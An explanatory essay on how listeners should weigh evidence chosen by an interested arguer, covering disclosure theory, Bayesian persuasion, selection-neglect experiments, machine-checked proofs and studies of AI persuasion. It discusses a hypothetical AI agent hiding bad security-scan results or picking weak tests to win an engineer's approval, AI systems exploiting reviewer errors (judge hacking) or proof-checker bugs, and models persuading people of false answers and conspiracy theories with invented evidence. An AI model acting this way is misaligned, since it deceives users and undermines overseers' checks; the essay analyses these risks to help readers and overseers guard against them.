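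Stronger facts keep more of their evidential weight when an advocate selects them. Suppose a sign is favourable 60% of the time if the claim is true but only 0.1% of the time if it is false. A favourable sign seen at random has a likelihood ratio of 600. If an advocate picks it from ten such signs, the ratio is still about 100, because a false claim has only about a 1% chance of producing even one. If the advocate picks it from 1,000, the ratio falls to about 1.6. The weight of an advocate's fact therefore depends on both how strong it is and how many signs the advocate could choose from.

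Listeners often don't know which rule the arguer followed. A listener who thinks it equally likely that the arguer picked three favourable signs out of ten to report, or reported every favourable sign, has to average the probabilities under the two rules. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.98, so the three facts should barely change the listener's view.

The user can avoid this problem by choosing the examples. They can get a list of cities that have tried a congestion charge, pick three without knowing the results, and ask what happened in each, instead of asking for cities where the charge worked. If traffic fell in all three, the ratio is 3.4 however much the chatbot knows. This works only if the list is complete, so the user should not get it from an advocate for the charge.

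### When silence counts against the arguer

Economists have found conditions under which an arguer who wants to hide unfavourable facts reveals them all. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who earns more when a buyer purchases more. The salesman may report or conceal any piece of data about the product but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can see a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom proves that the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything left out. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year.

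The example of the bank's AI agent shows why this happens. Suppose the agent runs a security scan that grades each change from 1 to 5, with every grade equally common. It can show the engineer the real report or leave it out, and it aims to make the change look as good as possible. If the engineer took a missing report to mean an average change, worth 3, the agent would show the 4s and 5s. The missing reports would then be 1s, 2s and 3s, which average 2, so the agent would do better to show the 3s as well. That leaves the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so it would also show the 2s. An engineer who works this through will conclude that a missing report means a 1.

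The result depends on several conditions:

- The arguer can withhold facts but can't state false ones.
- The listener knows which conclusion the arguer wants to support.
- The listener can tell when the arguer is holding something back.
- Reporting costs nothing, and the listener can take in everything.
- The listener treats silence as bad news, and the arguer expects this.

A listener who doesn't know what the arguer knows can't tell whether anything is missing. It is then no longer right to assume the worst, because the arguer may have had nothing to report. Milgrom acknowledges that the model takes an extreme view here, since the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

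Suppose the agent scans only half of the changes and the engineer can't tell which half. Out of 100 changes, 50 have no scan, with an average grade of 3. If the agent hides the reports of the 20 that scored 1 or 2, the 70 changes without a report average about 2.6. The agent still does better by showing any grade of 3 or more, but the engineer now treats a change that scored 1 as a 2.6. The engineer can fix this without reading the agent's argument more closely by making the scan compulsory, because a missing report then means a 1 again.

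It is harder to fix with a chatbot, since no user knows everything the chatbot has learned about traffic. Readers also have limited time, a case Milgrom studies too. If the buyer can take in only some of the facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one reported. In the ten-signs example with room for three, which is a simple case of this, the listener learns little about the other seven signs when the arguer fills all three places. If the arguer comes up with only two, the other eight must be unfavourable, and the ratio falls to 0.09.

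Competition between arguers can protect a listener who isn't sceptical or doesn't know what to ask. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that if informed parties have sufficiently opposed interests, even a naive listener can reach the decision that full information would support, because each side has a reason to reveal what the other hides. Courts rely on opposing counsel for much the same reason. Yudkowsky thinks a pair of opposed arguers is almost as good as one curious inquirer in the case of the two boxes, but he doubts that this holds for questions with more than two sides.

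A limit on space weakens this remedy as well. If the opponent has room for three unfavourable signs from the same ten, and both arguers fill their places, the listener learns only that between three and seven signs were favourable. That is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is exactly 1. Both arguers can fill their places 82% of the time. The exchange is informative only when one side finds fewer than three signs. If the opponent can find just two unfavourable signs, the other eight are favourable and the ratio is about 11. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing verifiable facts is costly, adding another informed party can leave the listener worse off, because each party may disclose less when others might do it instead.

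### Choosing what to investigate

Even an arguer who must report everything they find can still choose what to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show how much this choice can sway a listener who makes no mistakes. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of error equally bad, so the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty.

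The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must report the full outcome. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30% of defendants if the investigation always revealed the truth.

The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. Let the investigation point to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for a fraction *x* of the innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is

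30 ÷ (30 + 70*x*)

The judge convicts as long as the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so *x* can be as large as 3/7, which is 30 innocent defendants. The judge then convicts 60 defendants out of 100, half of them innocent.

No investigation can lead to conviction in more than 60% of cases. Since the judge reasons correctly, their belief that the defendant is guilty must average 30% after the investigation, the same as before it. The judge convicts only if that belief is at least 50%, so if a fraction *p* of cases end in conviction, the average belief is at least 0.5*p*. The average is 0.3, so *p* can't exceed 0.6.

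The judge's beliefs are accurate throughout. When the investigation points to guilt, the probability of guilt really is 50%, and when it points to innocence, the defendant is certainly innocent. But the investigation doesn't make the judge right more often. Acquitting everyone would have been correct in 70 cases out of 100, and the judge is still correct in exactly 70, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision changes only when the probability of guilt reaches 50%. Evidence that lowers the probability below 30% doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since the judge would have acquitted anyway.

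A stricter standard of proof protects the judge. By the same reasoning, the highest possible conviction rate is 30% divided by the probability of guilt that the judge requires. If the judge requires 90%, the prosecutor can win at most a third of cases, and the judge convicts only about 3 innocent people per 100 defendants.

An AI agent that honestly reports every test result could still use the prosecutor's method by choosing tests that all safe changes pass and many unsafe ones pass too. To guard against this, the engineer would need to choose the tests, or at least know how often unsafe changes pass them. If the engineer approves changes by default, an agent that wants approval has no reason to run an informative test. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can benefit only when the listener wouldn't already do what the persuader wants.

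### Whether people allow for selection

These models assume that listeners consider what they haven't seen. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people do this even when they have obviously heard only one side. They gave 137 students six short legal cases based on real ones, including child custody disputes. Everyone read the background to a case. Some students then read the plaintiff's arguments, some the defendant's, some neither, and some, acting as jurors, both. They all estimated how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides voted for the plaintiff.

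Students who had read both sides estimated 11.3 votes on average, compared with 12.3 for those who had read only the plaintiff's side and 9.5 for those who had read only the defendant's. The students also gave a range around each estimate that they were 90% sure contained the true number. These ranges were slightly narrower among students who had read only one side (10.4 votes, against 11.1), so those students were more confident although they knew less. Their estimates were no more accurate than those of students who had read both sides, and were less accurate if they had read only the plaintiff's side.

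The arguments added no facts to the background, and the researchers had made them easy to predict from it. A student reading the father's case for custody could have worked out most of what the mother would argue. The bias was largest when both sides had strong, equally persuasive arguments. An AI system that can argue well for either side could create those conditions for its users on many more questions.

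Enke (2020) designed the experiment in *What You See Is All There Is* to remove almost everything that might make selection hard to think about. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. It hid the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

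In one task, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six was 110. A control group saw the same four numbers and a 70 in place of each hidden one. Its average estimate was 109.8. The 74 participants with hidden numbers gave an average estimate of 119.4, about halfway between 110 and the 130 they would get by ignoring the hidden numbers.

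This average combines two groups. About half of the participants used a reasonably consistent method, and 87% of these either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or didn't correct at all. Enke argues that the hidden numbers often didn't come to mind. Almost 80% of participants could give the right average for numbers above or below 100 when asked, so most had the necessary skill. In another version, the computer hid numbers at random, which should have made the correction easy, but many people still averaged only the numbers they saw.

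People were also more likely to neglect the hidden numbers when the visible ones were harder to average. Some participants saw sets such as 150, 104, 148 and 114, while others saw 130 four times. Every hidden number was 70 in both cases, so the correction was equally simple. If the same thing happens with text, readers of a dense AI-written report full of accurate figures may be less likely to wonder what it omits.

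People also aren't sceptical enough when another person decides what to hide. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested disclosure theory with a simple game in which a sender chooses whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who must then act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were right. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, so the last condition of Milgrom's argument wasn't met. The same error appears when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' results, and it was worse when those others were more sophisticated.

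Experience may help, but not always quickly. Jin and colleagues found that receivers lacked scepticism when they didn't get repeated feedback. Enke gave one group six extra tasks beforehand and told them the true answer and what they would have earned each time. They still neglected the hidden numbers as much as before. Chatbot users usually get less feedback than that, because nobody shows them the facts that an answer left out.

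A direct reminder works better. When Enke told participants, in the instructions and on screen, to pay attention to the numbers they weren't shown, the average error fell from 50% of full neglect to 30%, and the median from 50% to 10%. Brenner and colleagues greatly reduced the bias in their legal cases by asking students to rate how strong the other side's case was compared with the one they had read. Most people in Barnett and colleagues' stick contest did allow for selection, perhaps because the researchers had first asked them which stick they expected the contestant to show. A chatbot user can likewise guess how strong the opposing case would be before deciding what to believe. But Enke's participants knew how many numbers the computer had hidden and whether those numbers were above or below 100, and a chatbot user rarely knows anything so definite about the facts an answer leaves out.

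## Checking an argument yourself

An arguer's skill and motives matter to a listener who can't check everything the arguer writes. If a listener could check an argument completely, it would support its conclusion equally well no matter who wrote it or why. Mathematical proofs come closest to being completely checkable, because a computer can check them step by step.

### Proofs that a computer can check

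On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant subtracts some of the terms that the permanent adds. The determinant is easy to calculate even for a large grid, and the new proofs show that the permanent isn't. Fortnow (2026) explains in *VP ≠ VNP* that, by Anthropic's proof, calculating the permanent of a large grid with *n* rows takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant *c*. That number eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*.

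The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted the result a day later, though he understood only a little of either proof. Both companies had also written their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) considers this a much higher standard than journals normally require.

In a Lean proof, every step must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A small program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. If the kernel works correctly, it never accepts a proof of something that doesn't follow from the axioms, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is zero and the ratio has no upper limit. An accepted proof is just as good even if its author was desperate for the conjecture to be true and threw away a million failed proofs first.

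A person still has to check that the lines of Lean code stating the theorem mean what people think they mean. The kernel can't do this, because it has no information about what anyone intended. For example, Lean's main library defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, so a carelessly written statement about division may be provable for a reason that has nothing to do with the original question.

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that no algorithm can solve a standard type of logic puzzle much faster than by trying every possibility. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than the one in its paper. The slower time still refutes the hypothesis, but Lean's kernel couldn't have detected the mismatch. Anthropic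 acknowledges in its notes that no machine checks whether its formal statement matches its paper. The company kept the statement short so that a reader could compare the two.

The statement can be tiny compared with the proof. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two independent programs to compare Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement.

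Writing the statement down before anyone looks for a proof prevents the arguer from replacing it with an easier one. Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) recommend keeping the statement in a separate file, but one of them warns that the statement itself may be wrong.

Suppose the bank's AI agent attached a Lean proof that its new software never takes the same payment twice. The engineer could ignore the agent's track record and its two pages of prose, but would still need to check how the statement defines "the same payment" and whether the proof covers the code the bank will run.

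A proved theorem may also be only weak evidence for the claim people care about most. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. When the physicist Daniel Harlow asked whether the new proof made P ≠ NP more likely, Aaronson raised his probability from 95% to 96%. His odds rose from 19:1 to 24:1, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Similarly, if an AI system proves one step of a policy argument and leaves the rest to the reader's judgement, the proof may be only weak evidence for the conclusion.

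### When the listener is wrong

People who check an argument may find that the mistake is their own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Experts had supplied the problems and worked out the answers, which were hard to guess. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to get several problems wrong, but the researchers consulted the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's, and the agent's final score was 49 out of 50.

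Anyone who had stuck with their prior and trusted the experts would have kept several wrong answers. A disagreement should worry an expert more when the other side is more accurate. Suppose experts' solutions are wrong 6% of the time and Astra's 2%, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers never match. Out of 10,000 problems, only the expert is wrong on 588, only Astra on 188, and both on 12. They disagree on all 788 of these problems, and Astra is right on about 75% of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a weaker model that solved 54% of the problems, would be right in only 7% of its disagreements with the same experts.

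The experts could go back to their own calculations and find the error, so they didn't have to take Astra's word for anything. If an expert and Astra had made the same error, they wouldn't have disagreed, and the expert would have had no reason to look again. In a version of the test without web search, Astra itself wrongly rejected two problems as impossible to solve.

### An arguer who searches for what the listener misses

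Unlike the physics agents, an arguer who wants approval has a reason to look for wrong answers that an expert would accept, and this can make a good checker nearly useless.

Suppose a listener catches 98% of flawed arguments and accepts every sound one. If the listener accepts a single argument drawn at random, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.02, or 50, so a listener who began at even odds should be 98% confident. Now suppose an arguer with a false claim can try out 100 flawed arguments in private and present one that passes. The chance that the listener would catch all 100 is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so the arguer succeeds about 87% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1/0.87, or about 1.15, and the listener should be only 54% confident.

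The listener is as careful as before and reads only one argument in both cases. The table gives the likelihood ratio of an argument that passes.

| Flawed arguments the arguer can try | Listener catches 98% | Listener catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.6 |

To get a ratio of 50 against an arguer with 100 tries, the listener would have to catch about 99.98% of flawed arguments.

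These figures are based on the assumptions that each flawed argument has an independent chance of passing, that the arguer can predict which ones will pass, that sound arguments always pass, and that the arguer has a sound argument whenever the claim is true. Real flawed arguments often resemble one another, so 100 of them may give the arguer far fewer than 100 independent tries, which would leave the ratio higher. But if the arguer discovers a type of mistake that the listener always misses, it can reuse it without searching further.

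Predicting a human listener is difficult, but an arguer can predict an AI reviewer by testing arguments on a copy of it. Training can also produce arguments that exploit a reviewer's mistakes, even if the system has no intention to deceive. If developers reward a model whenever a reviewer approves its answers, training will favour whatever gets approval, including errors that the reviewer overlooks. This can cause judge hacking, which means winning approval by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right.

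This works so well only if the search is private. If the bank's agent had to submit each argument to the engineer, the engineer would see the rejected ones too. Under the assumptions above, an agent with a safe change would never have an argument rejected, so a single rejection would show that the change was unsafe. Real engineers sometimes reject sound arguments, so in practice a rejection is weaker evidence. Still, an engineer who approves the agent's fifth explanation should take the four rejected ones into account.

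An AI system could also search for weaknesses in a proof checker. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining problems. The search would fail if the checker never accepted a false proof, but one exploitable bug may be enough to get one accepted.

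Aaronson saw no sign that this had happened. Until then, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that had a Lean certificate, though several results without one had been retracted. Using several checkers also makes such an attack harder. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the release that two independently written kernels had accepted the full proof. A false proof would have had to exploit a bug in each of them as well as in Lean's own kernel.

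### Steering someone with valid reasoning

An arguer can mislead even a listener who never accepts a flawed step, by choosing which valid steps to show. These steps needn't contain any new information about the world, unlike the favourable facts an advocate picks out. Demski (2016) proves in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that a "troll" can push a mathematician's probabilities for unproved statements up or down by showing the mathematician only true theorems. The proof applies to a mathematician who revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule after seeing each new proof.

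Take two unproved statements, A and B. The mathematician gives each a probability of 1/2 and considers them independent, so there are four equally likely possibilities:

- A and B are both true.
- A is true and B is false.
- A is false and B is true.
- A and B are both false.

The troll now shows a proof that A implies B. This rules out the case where A is true and B is false. A is true in only one of the three remaining cases, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

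The troll can reverse this with a third statement, C, that is also independent and has a probability of 1/2. A proof that C implies A rules out the cases where C is true and A is false. Those cases are half of the remaining probability that A is false, so the probability of A goes back up to 1/2. Each theorem of the form "A implies something" halves the odds on A, and each of the form "something implies A" doubles them. Ten of the first kind in a row would lower the mathematician's probability for A from 50% to about 0.1%.

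Each of these updates is reasonable on its own. Demski gives the example of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The theorem depends on an assumption called the axiom of choice, and learning that it has this consequence may make a person doubt the axiom.

The troll never runs out of suitable theorems. No computer program that always finishes can separate all provable statements from all refutable ones. Demski uses this to show that if a computer can calculate the mathematician's probabilities, there is always some provable statement B that the mathematician thinks is at most 50% likely if A is true. Since B is provable, so is "A implies B".

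But if B is provable, then "if A is false, B is true" is also provable. If the mathematician in the example saw both implications, they would learn only that B is true, and the probability of A would stay at 1/2. The troll lowers it by showing only "if A is true, B is true".

In a follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski points out that the troll can also succeed with weaker theorems. If each theorem cuts the odds by only a tenth, 44 of them will lower a 50% belief to about 1%.

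Something similar can happen to a person reading about the congestion charge. A chatbot could point out that if the charge permanently reduces traffic, thousands of drivers must have found another way to travel or stayed at home, rising incomes can't have brought them all back, and delivery vans can't have filled the space they left. Each inference is valid, but the reader may not have considered these conditions, and so becomes less confident that the charge works. The chatbot could make the same reader more confident by listing what would have to be true if the charge didn't work.

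*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) presents a remedy by Sam Eisenstat. The mathematician imagines that true statements arrive one at a time, drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution, and that any statement that contradicts the earlier ones by simple logic is skipped. When someone proves a statement, the mathematician updates both on its being true and on its having come next in the sequence.

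This limits what the troll can do. An unsettled statement could always be the next one drawn, however many implications the troll has shown. If A and its negation each have a 1% chance in the lottery, the mathematician's probability for A can't fall below 1% or rise above 99% until someone settles the question. The probabilities also converge to values that don't depend on the order of the proofs.

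The limits are weak for most statements. As a reader notes in the comments on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, the lottery's probabilities must add up to 1, so at most 100 statements can have a chance of 1% or more. For nearly all the others, the troll can still move the mathematician's belief almost from 0 to 1. According to another comment, the mathematician also doesn't learn to expect selection, so even after a long run of one-sided theorems, they still expect the next statement to come from the same lottery.

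The natural solution would be for the mathematician to allow for how the troll chose each theorem, as a listener should with selected facts. A colleague suggested something like this to Demski, who had not found a good way to model it in 2016. When Demski returned to the problem of filtered evidence in 2020, a serious difficulty remained. To know why a speaker said something, a listener may need to know everything the speaker will say later. No listener with limited computing power can always work that out, and an overseer has even less hope when the speaker is more capable.

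A reader can at least check whether the opposite claim has the same consequence. Suppose an argument against the charge is that some people will be worse off if it works. Some people will also be worse off if it doesn't work, because drivers still have to pay it, so this consequence isn't evidence of whether the charge works.

### Checks that cost little

Most questions people ask chatbots are too vague to formalize in Lean, but parts of the answers are often easy to check. For example, a reader can look up a traffic figure in its source in a few minutes. The reader is then relying on whoever counted the cars instead of on the chatbot, but still doesn't know how the chatbot chose the city.

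Calculations are also easy to repeat, especially if they end in a number. Chandra and colleagues found formulas hard to compare because the same formula can take many forms, so they gave the agents specific values to put in and compared the resulting numbers. A chatbot user can similarly ask for a number instead of a general explanation of how drivers respond to prices. For example, the user can ask how many trips a £10 charge would prevent in a city with 100,000 car trips a day, and then work through the figures in a spreadsheet.

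Predictions are a useful check because the arguer can't pick from results that nobody has seen yet. If an AI argues that a congestion charge works, the user can ask what next year's traffic count should show if it does and what it should show if it doesn't. The prediction tests the argument only if the two answers differ. If traffic always falls in August, a prediction that it will fall this August will come true whether or not the charge works.

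The user can check a few randomly chosen steps of a long report. This is likely to catch widespread errors but likely to miss a single crucial one. Suppose a report has 40 citations and the user checks five. If ten of the 40 are false, the user has a 78% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 12.5%. Finding no errors is therefore 4.6 times as likely with a clean report as with one containing ten false citations, but only 1.14 times as likely as with a report containing one. The user should pick the five after the report is finished, since an arguer who knew which citations would be checked could put the false ones elsewhere.

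Another AI system can help find the step that needs checking. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, which had no Lean version. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI models found apparent problems in Masullo's draft within hours. A mathematician doesn't need to trust a model that points out a gap, because they can read that step and see whether it follows.

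## Experiments on whether AI persuades better for true conclusions than for false ones

A persuader's success is evidence for its conclusion only if the persuader has a truth advantage, meaning it succeeds more often with true claims than with false ones. Researchers can measure that advantage by having the same persuader argue for true claims in some conversations and false claims in others.

Only a few experiments have measured whether AI systems persuade better for true conclusions than for false ones. Many more have measured how persuasive the systems are, and their results help explain why an advantage for true conclusions is hard to find.

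### Persuasion by volume

In the study of British policy issues by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated their agreement with a stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Some talked to one of 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had been paid to research the issues for about eight hours. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

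The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations, but they still lost to it by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, give or take 1.7).

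The restriction also reduced the number of checkable factual claims the AI made, from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Among both human and AI persuaders, those who made more factual claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell which persuaders were inaccurate. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05.

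*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar pattern in three larger experiments, with 76,977 people in the UK and 19 models. The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Models told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

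The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. These conversations also contained about 22 claims instead of the usual five or six, so each included roughly six or seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

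The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, they found no sign that false claims persuaded people more than the same number of true ones would have. A model that has to produce more facts may run out of good ones. False claims are still a problem for listeners if they work as well as true ones, because a persuader who needs them loses no persuasiveness by using them.

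One of the techniques that made models more persuasive resembles the private search for arguments described in the previous section. At each turn, the model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would persuade the listener most. For the open-source models in the second experiment, the technique raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

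Most of the stances in both studies were political opinions on issues like tax and immigration. But researchers need questions with known answers to measure whether AI persuades better for true conclusions than for false ones.

### A quiz with right and wrong advice

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 Americans a ten-question quiz with two answer choices per question. Some questions tested general knowledge, such as whether Darwin made his scientific voyage on the Beagle. Others asked for predictions, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks, and the researchers scored these once they knew the outcome.

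One group of 180 participants took the quiz alone. The others discussed each question by text with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that the advice "may or may not be helpful" and weren't allowed to search the web. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders earned a £10 bonus.

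Claude often supported wrong answers with convincing details. It told one quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour, and claimed to remember studying this in a history of science class.

Quiz takers agreed with Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%, a ratio of 2.4. Claude was more persuasive than the humans for both right and wrong answers, but a quiz taker's agreement with Claude was weaker evidence that the answer was right.

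Both ratios overstate what the arguments contributed, because quiz takers already knew some of the answers. A person who knows that Neil Armstrong was the first to walk on the moon will agree with a persuader who names Armstrong and disagree with one who names somebody else, even if neither gives a good argument.

The people who took the quiz alone show how large this effect is. They answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. If they had been paired with a persuader who was assigned an answer but sent no messages, they would have chosen the persuader's answer 70.2% of the time when it was right and 29.8% of the time when it was wrong. That is a ratio of 2.4, which is higher than Claude's.

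The table compares the silent persuader with the real ones. The figures for Claude and the human persuaders differ slightly from those above because they are calculated from the share of correct answers. For their measure of agreement, Liu and colleagues scored predictions by recent trends instead of by what happened, so it isn't directly comparable with the results of people who took the quiz alone. The last column gives the average score when the persuader argues for the right answer half the time.

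| Persuader | Quiz takers chose its answer when it was right | Quiz takers chose its answer when it was wrong | Ratio | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.4 | 70.2% |
| Another participant | 78.0% | 37.6% | 2.1 | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.8 | 68.8% |

Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance.

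Comparing odds is fairer than comparing percentages, because people who already get 70% right have less room to improve than to get worse. People taking the quiz alone had odds of 2.4 to 1 of choosing the right answer. Those odds rose to 4.7 to 1 when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 1.2 to 1 when it argued for the wrong one. Claude roughly doubled the odds of whichever answer it defended, as would a persuader that was no better at arguing for true answers than for false ones.

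A quiz taker who treated Claude's argument as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.9 would be counting their own knowledge twice, since the ratio is that high mainly because quiz takers often knew the answer before Claude wrote anything. If they were already 70% sure of an answer and Claude argued for it, they would become 82% sure.

The estimate of no truth advantage is rough, and it depends on which questions are included. On each of 12 questions, more than 90% of people taking the quiz alone answered correctly, so Claude could barely raise accuracy on them. Without those questions, Claude raised accuracy by 15.3 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 10.9 points when arguing for wrong ones, which suggests some advantage for the truth. Without the prediction questions, the gain was about 14 points and the loss about 19, which suggests an advantage for wrong answers.

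In a second experiment, which replaced the predictions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for incorrect ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* also found no overall persuasive advantage for true answers over false ones, although one appeared among participants who were already very confident of their answers.

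Quiz takers became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. The share who accepted Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while the share who accepted its right answers didn't fall significantly. People who stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards (60.5%, compared with 72.6%). This suggests that catching one false argument can help protect a person from later ones, but the person has to know the answer to at least one question.

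A persuader's tone is not a reliable warning. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than people did, and suggested that this may partly explain why it was more persuasive. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI systems used such words less often than human persuaders and were still more persuasive.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

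Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, avoided much of the problem of prior knowledge by studying people who were unsure. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory that they neither firmly believed nor firmly rejected. They rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random.

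An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for a true conclusion. Belief started at about 55 on average, so it had similar room to rise or fall.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed almost all safeguards, with instructions that allowed it to invent evidence. Arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points on average, and arguing against one lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that chance could easily produce. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. Its arguments for them raised belief by 11.9 points, and its arguments against them lowered belief by 12.9.

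One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government controls people's behaviour with chemtrails, chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft. GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

A typical participant reacted less strongly, but still too much. Someone who moves from 55% to 69% treats the conversation as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. GPT-4o moved people by about the same amount whether it argued for the truth or against it, so a change of average size was almost no evidence about which side was right.

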